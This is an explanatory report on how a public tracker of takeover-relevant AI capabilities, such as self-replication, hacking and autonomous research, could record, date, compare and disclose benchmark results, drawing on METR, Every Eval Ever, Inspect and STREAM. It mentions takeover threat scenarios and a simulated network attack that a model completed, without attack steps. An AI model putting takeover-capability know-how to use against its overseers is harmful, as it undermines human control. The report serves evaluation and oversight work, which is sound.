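| Exact model | Claude Opus 4.5; snapshot not recorded | McCaslin and colleagues |
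| Model's release date | November 24, 2025 | Reuel and colleagues |
| Safeguards active in the test | Not recorded | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Harness | Run in METR's Vivaria software; agent program not recorded | Batzner and colleagues |
| Token budget | Not recorded | Batzner and colleagues |
| Attempts | Six to eight per task | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Who ran it | METR, independent of the developer | Batzner and colleagues |
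| Run date | By December 19, 2025 | Batzner and colleagues |
| Publication date | December 19, 2025 | Inferred |
| Score | 4 hours 49 minutes | Batzner and colleagues |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Human baseline | Built into the scale, which is skilled people's working time | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Ceiling | Unclear above eight hours, because only 14 tasks were that long | Inferred |
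| Status | Valid for its version; 320 minutes on version 1.1 | Inferred |

"Not recorded" means that whoever filled in the record had no figure. METR may still have set a token limit, and may even have published it. Every Eval Ever follows the same principle. Contributors leave out unknown settings and the record marks them as absent, so that nobody mistakes a default value for a fact.

The harness field matters most for agent tasks. Batzner and colleagues list results on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the findings of published research from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the Claude Code harness and 42.2% in the CORE-Agent harness. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code and 51.1% in CORE-Agent. A tracker would therefore show a large improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 if it used only Claude Code, but a decline if it used only CORE-Agent.

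The version field should include the answer format as well as the benchmark's name. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found that OpenAI had tested o3 on an early, single-answer variant of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio required models to select every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If a tracker replaced OpenAI's figure with SecureBio's and labelled both "VCT", o3 would seem to have got worse. OpenAI's figures alone would hide o3's improvement over o1.

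A tracker meant to show how old its scores are needs stricter date rules than the Every Eval Ever format, which requires the date a record was created but not the date of the test. A 2024 result copied yesterday could therefore carry only yesterday's date. The tracker should require the test date or, if that is unknown, the latest date the test could have been run. Storing the publication date separately would also show whether a delay came from testing, publishing or copying.

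Every Eval Ever also stores the lowest and highest possible scores, but the highest achievable score may be below the stored maximum, as on ExploitGym. A separate field for the highest achievable score would let the tracker show how much further scores on a test can rise.

Most published results don't include enough information to complete this record. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Among agent benchmarks, none of the combinations included the evaluation plan and limits. A tracker that rejected incomplete records would be almost empty, so a sensible compromise is to accept all records but draw trend lines only through scores with a known version, model, harness, evaluator and date.

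### Empty cells, zeros and old scores

An empty cell in a tracker could mean that nobody has tested the model, that the model refused to answer, or that the testers withheld the result. Readers may take the empty cell as a sign that the model can't do the task. A tracker should therefore label each of these cases differently, and distinguish all three from a test that the model attempted and failed.

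Even a real zero needs the number of attempts beside it. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

"0 of 10" is more informative than "0%" because it includes the number of attempts. No successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, while none in 100 is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Both limits apply only to the harness and budget that the testers used.

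Some zero scores come from broken software. Batzner and colleagues reran tests that HELM, a Stanford project, had run on an older model, Pythia. On one reasoning test, HELM's published records contained empty answers, each scored as zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced actual answers and scored low, but above zero. If a model gets zero on a test where weaker models succeed, the tracker's maintainers should read some of its answers before they publish the score.

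TakeOverBench already shows each score's age in months. It should also show how many frontier models have come out since the tested one, because the pace of releases varies. In April 2026, its RepliBench score was 13 months old, and Anthropic had released four Opus models since the tested model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released four more in the next six months. If the score had stayed unchanged, its age would have risen by less than half in that time, while the number of newer Opus models doubled.

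To count missed models, the maintainers need a public list of the models they consider frontier and a fixed rule for adding to it. Otherwise they could make any row look worse by counting minor releases. Both measures of age still understate the delay, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

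A tracker should visibly mark saturated tests because their flat lines look like a pause in progress. It could present scores near the ceiling as lower bounds on the ability being tested, and add the mark when the best score is within its margin of error of the highest achievable score. This rule would miss tests where scores bunch together lower down, so the maintainers should also check whether the top models' scores differ by more than chance.

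Estimated scores should look different from measured ones and come with a range. They should never count as record scores, since otherwise a model could top a chart without anyone having tested it. When a measured score becomes available, it should replace the estimate on the chart, but the old estimate should remain accessible so that readers can see how accurate such estimates have been.

### Thresholds and the single percentage

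A threshold marked "dangerous" can affect readers more than the scores do. When TakeOverBench raised its target from eight hours to 40, a model's displayed score fell by four-fifths. A tracker should therefore state who proposed each threshold, when, for what decision and how firmly. Sarma and colleagues, for example, would revise their longer forecasts if AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own. A tracker should label that threshold as a reason to revisit a forecast, not as the point where a takeover becomes possible.

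Many tests have no justified threshold, and the chart should not show a threshold line for them. STREAM calls for companies to state which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability. Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none of the reports specified concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

A single "takeover percentage" would need a threshold for each ability and a formula for combining them. Suppose a scenario requires two abilities, and system A scores 90% and 10% on them while system B scores 50% on both. Both systems average 50%, but multiplying the scores gives A 9% and B 25%, and taking the lower score gives A 10% and B 50%. Each formula has a plausible justification, but none gives a probability of takeover, because the scores don't measure opportunity, propensity or how people would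 respond.

Reuel and colleagues also avoid giving a single overall verdict. Their system flags missing information and conflicting results but has no letter grades or pass mark. A takeover tracker could similarly show, side by side, the newest evidence for each ability that a scenario requires. It should also indicate whether the scores all came from one model or from several.

### When to rerun a test

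Open Philanthropy's list of open research questions included which improvements to a released model's tools or prompts should trigger a new test. The answer would depend on how much such improvements raise performance. The triggers below are all inferred, but they are reasonable starting points until someone settles this.

| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a frontier model | Run question sets at once and agent tests within six weeks | The shortest recent gap between Opus releases was 42 days |
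| A better harness appears | Retest the leading old model along with the new one | Otherwise the harness's contribution looks like progress in the model |
| Three months pass without a run | Test the best available model | Several small updates can add up to a large change |
| Someone finds faulty tasks or leaked answers | Rescore old runs if the answers are on file | The ranking may change without any new test |
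| An incident shows an ability that tests missed | Rerun the nearest test and look for a better one | The existing score may be too low |

Testers with a limited budget could start with the tests where newer models' estimated scores differ most from the last measured scores. Self-replication tests would rank high because their published results are so old.

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. They want monitoring that combines several imperfect indicators and can detect sudden jumps as well as extrapolate trends. They also suggest benchmarks with new questions every month. New questions help against leaked answers, but their difficulty could change from round to round, as on ForecastBench, so a tracker would need to keep some questions the same in every round.

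### Replacing a test without losing the trend

Before a harder version of a test replaces the old one, the tracker's maintainers should run both on the same weak, middling and strong models, preferably while developers still offer the older models. They should plot each version's scores as a separate line and keep running the old version until at least one new frontier model has a score on both.

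The lines can be joined by multiplying all the old scores by a conversion factor only if that factor is about the same for every model. METR's January 2026 revision raised some models' time horizons and lowered others, so no single factor would have worked. When the factors differ this much, the tracker should keep the lines separate and compare their slopes during the overlap. Similar slopes would suggest that the trend didn't depend on the choice of test.

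Maintainers should remove a test from the main chart when its best scores have reached the ceiling for two successive frontier releases, when an audit finds errors large enough to change the ranking, or when nobody can run the test any more. They should keep the old results available. The test may still be worth running on open-weight models, since it can show when they reach a level that proprietary models passed earlier.

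Readers currently have little way to find out whether a benchmark is still in use. Evaluation Cards has a voluntary field for whether a benchmark or model is active, deprecated or superseded, but Reuel and colleagues found that it was empty for all 635 benchmarks they covered.

### Corrections and costs

Every Eval Ever never overwrites an accepted record. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old record gets a pointer to the new one. If the original data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason. If two groups disagree about a result and the available information can't settle the disagreement, the maintainers can mark the result as disputed and keep both versions.

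Anyone whose analysis relied on the old figure can still find it and see what changed. However, Batzner and colleagues describe these procedures as a proposal, since no dispute had yet arisen. The system also can't update scores that have been copied elsewhere. A tracker that copies scores should store a link to each original record and check it regularly, so that its charts reflect corrections like METR's in March 2026.

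Question sets cost very little to run. Batzner and colleagues estimate that testing an expensive model on a typical benchmark costs about $1.60, assuming 1,000 short questions and an AI grader. Agent tests cost far more, with the CORE-Bench Hard runs they list costing between $68 and $412 each. At $200 per run, testing 20 models a year on ten agent benchmarks, with three runs of each, would cost $120,000. Staff and new tasks would add to this, and creating tasks can cost far more than running them, as with EquiStamp's proposed hacking benchmark.

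Sarma and colleagues name the US National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and philanthropic organisations as possible funders of independent testing. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. That range would cover the runs above, but a tracker needs money for as long as it is meant to provide current scores. A funder that wants to follow a long-term trend should pay for reruns and repairs as well as a benchmark's launch. The tracker should show the date its funding ends.

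### Inspect, Every Eval Ever and STREAM in use

The people who maintain a tracker don't have to build their own testing software. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* explains that the institute made its testing software, Inspect, public in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own frontier evaluations. In June 2026 the institute added a guide to its working methods. Inspect Evals, a separate collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, began as a joint project of UK AISI, the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection.

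| Tool or standard | What it provides | State in 2026 | What a tracker would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Software for running tests | In use at AISI and METR | Tests, fixed settings and a schedule |
| Inspect Evals | Ready-made tests | More than 120 tests; new ones stay in outside repositories | Checks on each test's quality and relevance |
| Every Eval Ever | A common format and a public store of results | More than 200,000 results by May | A required run date, a ceiling and a list of missed models |
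| Evaluation Cards | Pages that display results and flag gaps | 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks | Links to takeover scenarios |
| STREAM | A checklist for companies' reports | Version 1, for chemical and biological benchmarks only | Versions for hacking, replication and AI research |

Inspect Evals shows how hard it is to maintain many tests in one place. It had more than 70 tests in July 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and later passed 120. It stopped accepting code for new tests on May 8, 2026, for two reasons given in its *About the Register*. Tests often require particular versions of other software, and these requirements can conflict when all the tests are in one package. Thorough quality checks also made adding a test slow, but skipping them would have left users with unreliable tests.

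Contributors now keep new tests in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to them. This lets one test change without breaking another. However, the quality checks on these outside tests are minimal, and a small team may stop maintaining its repository. A tracker that uses such a test should record the exact version of the code and keep a copy if the licence permits.

The Every Eval Ever format has spread quickly. By May 4, 2026, its store covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes tools that convert results from Inspect and two other harnesses automatically and check each submission. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. Outside AI research, the open-source website-building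 project Drupal chose the format for its own AI tests, as Drupal's *[Layer 2] Cross-project result envelope tracking* records.

The dataset is large, but in 98% of the records the contributors marked the service that ran the model as unknown or left it out. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format only partly supports tests with several agents. A takeover tracker would need such tests, given how many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

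STREAM asks for more explanation than either of the EvalEval Coalition's projects, including how experts wrote the grading criteria and how long a company had to interpret the results before release. When Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from spring 2025, all three failed seven of the 23 criteria in their comparison. Each of the other 16 was met at least partly by one or more reports. None of the reports showed an example question or fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities. The reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison is a baseline and can't measure STREAM's uptake. Repeating it on current system cards would show whether reporting has improved.

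STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, so a company could describe an irrelevant benchmark perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that following STREAM would not make a bad test good. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds a useful requirement to state what decision or use the evaluation should inform.

### Publishing or withholding dangerous results

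Detailed results could help people misuse AI. Test questions may contain hazardous information, a description of the testers' methods may show how to get past safeguards, and even a plain score can help an attacker choose the most useful model. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after an alarming result.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure for evaluations of biological risk. The public would normally get the main findings, the models tested, sample tasks and the study's limitations. Trusted organisations would also get full threat models and detailed methods. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would not be shared.

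The proper level of disclosure may depend on the result, and the Forum allows this for several items, including the main findings. If companies publish reassuring findings and restrict alarming ones, a public tracker will make AI look safer than it is. Its readers would not know that anything was missing, because a withheld result looks the same as a test that never took place.

McCaslin and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which a company omits sensitive details from its public report, gives them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. A tracker could then show "tested, result withheld", with the date and the name of the body that checked it. Companies should also decide what they will publish before they see the result, so that they can't withhold a finding just because the score is high. This rule is an inference,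 and it would need an exception for an urgent weakness that a company can fix before disclosure.

The case for publishing a score is usually strong, because it helps the public a great deal and an attacker relatively little. Tasks and detailed methods need different treatment because they are more useful to attackers, and publishing the tasks also risks contamination. Reed and colleagues suggest that a single example question, with hazardous parts removed if necessary, would show readers what a private test measures while keeping most of the protection.

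### Independent tests and developers' own results

McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for years. These cases are a reason to want outside testers, but they are not evidence that AI companies have done the same.

A tracker limited to independently confirmed scores would be nearly empty. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Developers can also test unreleased models and versions without safeguards that outsiders cannot, and they have larger budgets, so excluding their results would remove some of the most recent and best-elicited evidence.

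Developers document their results less well than outside parties do. For 180 pairs that both had reported, outside parties gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while developers gave none. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of this could be due to chance, because the comparison ignores sampling error. On a test with only 40 tasks, like Cybench, two tasks change the score by five percentage points.

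A tracker should show developers' and independent testers' results with clear labels and never average the two. To show a trend, it should preferably use results from one independent tester who keeps the settings constant. A developer's higher score can count as evidence that the model has the ability, provided the tasks were sound and someone checked for cheating. A developer's lower score should not cancel a higher independent one, because the outside testers may have used better methods.

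Outside testers also need rules to protect their independence, since they depend on companies for access. SecureBio, which follows its own principles and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, tested GPT-5.5 before release and published its own report, separate from OpenAI's. A tracker could record whether each tester had the right to publish without the developer's approval, which would be more informative than labeling the tester "independent".

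### Warning the public without false precision

Policymakers and the public often need a short answer. The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. But a short answer can hide doubts that a specialist would notice, and a projected date for "100%" can look much more certain than the few scores behind it justify.

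Evaluation Cards offers two views of the same records. The default view uses plain language, and readers can switch to a research view that shows the technical settings. If nobody recorded the prompting settings, for example, the plain view displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This keeps the caveat next to the score, where a hurried reader will see it.

A takeover tracker could lead with events, such as Claude Mythos Preview's success on the simulated network attack Cooling Tower, rather than percentages. The statement that a model first completed this attack in 2026 will remain true after newer models appear, while a claim that the best model has a 30% success rate could be out of date by the next release.

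Such a warning must accurately describe what happened, including that the attack took place in a simulation, but it doesn't need a precise success rate or an agreed threshold for danger. The tracker should then name the frontier models that nobody has tested on the same task, so that readers don't mistake the first model known to succeed for the only one that can.
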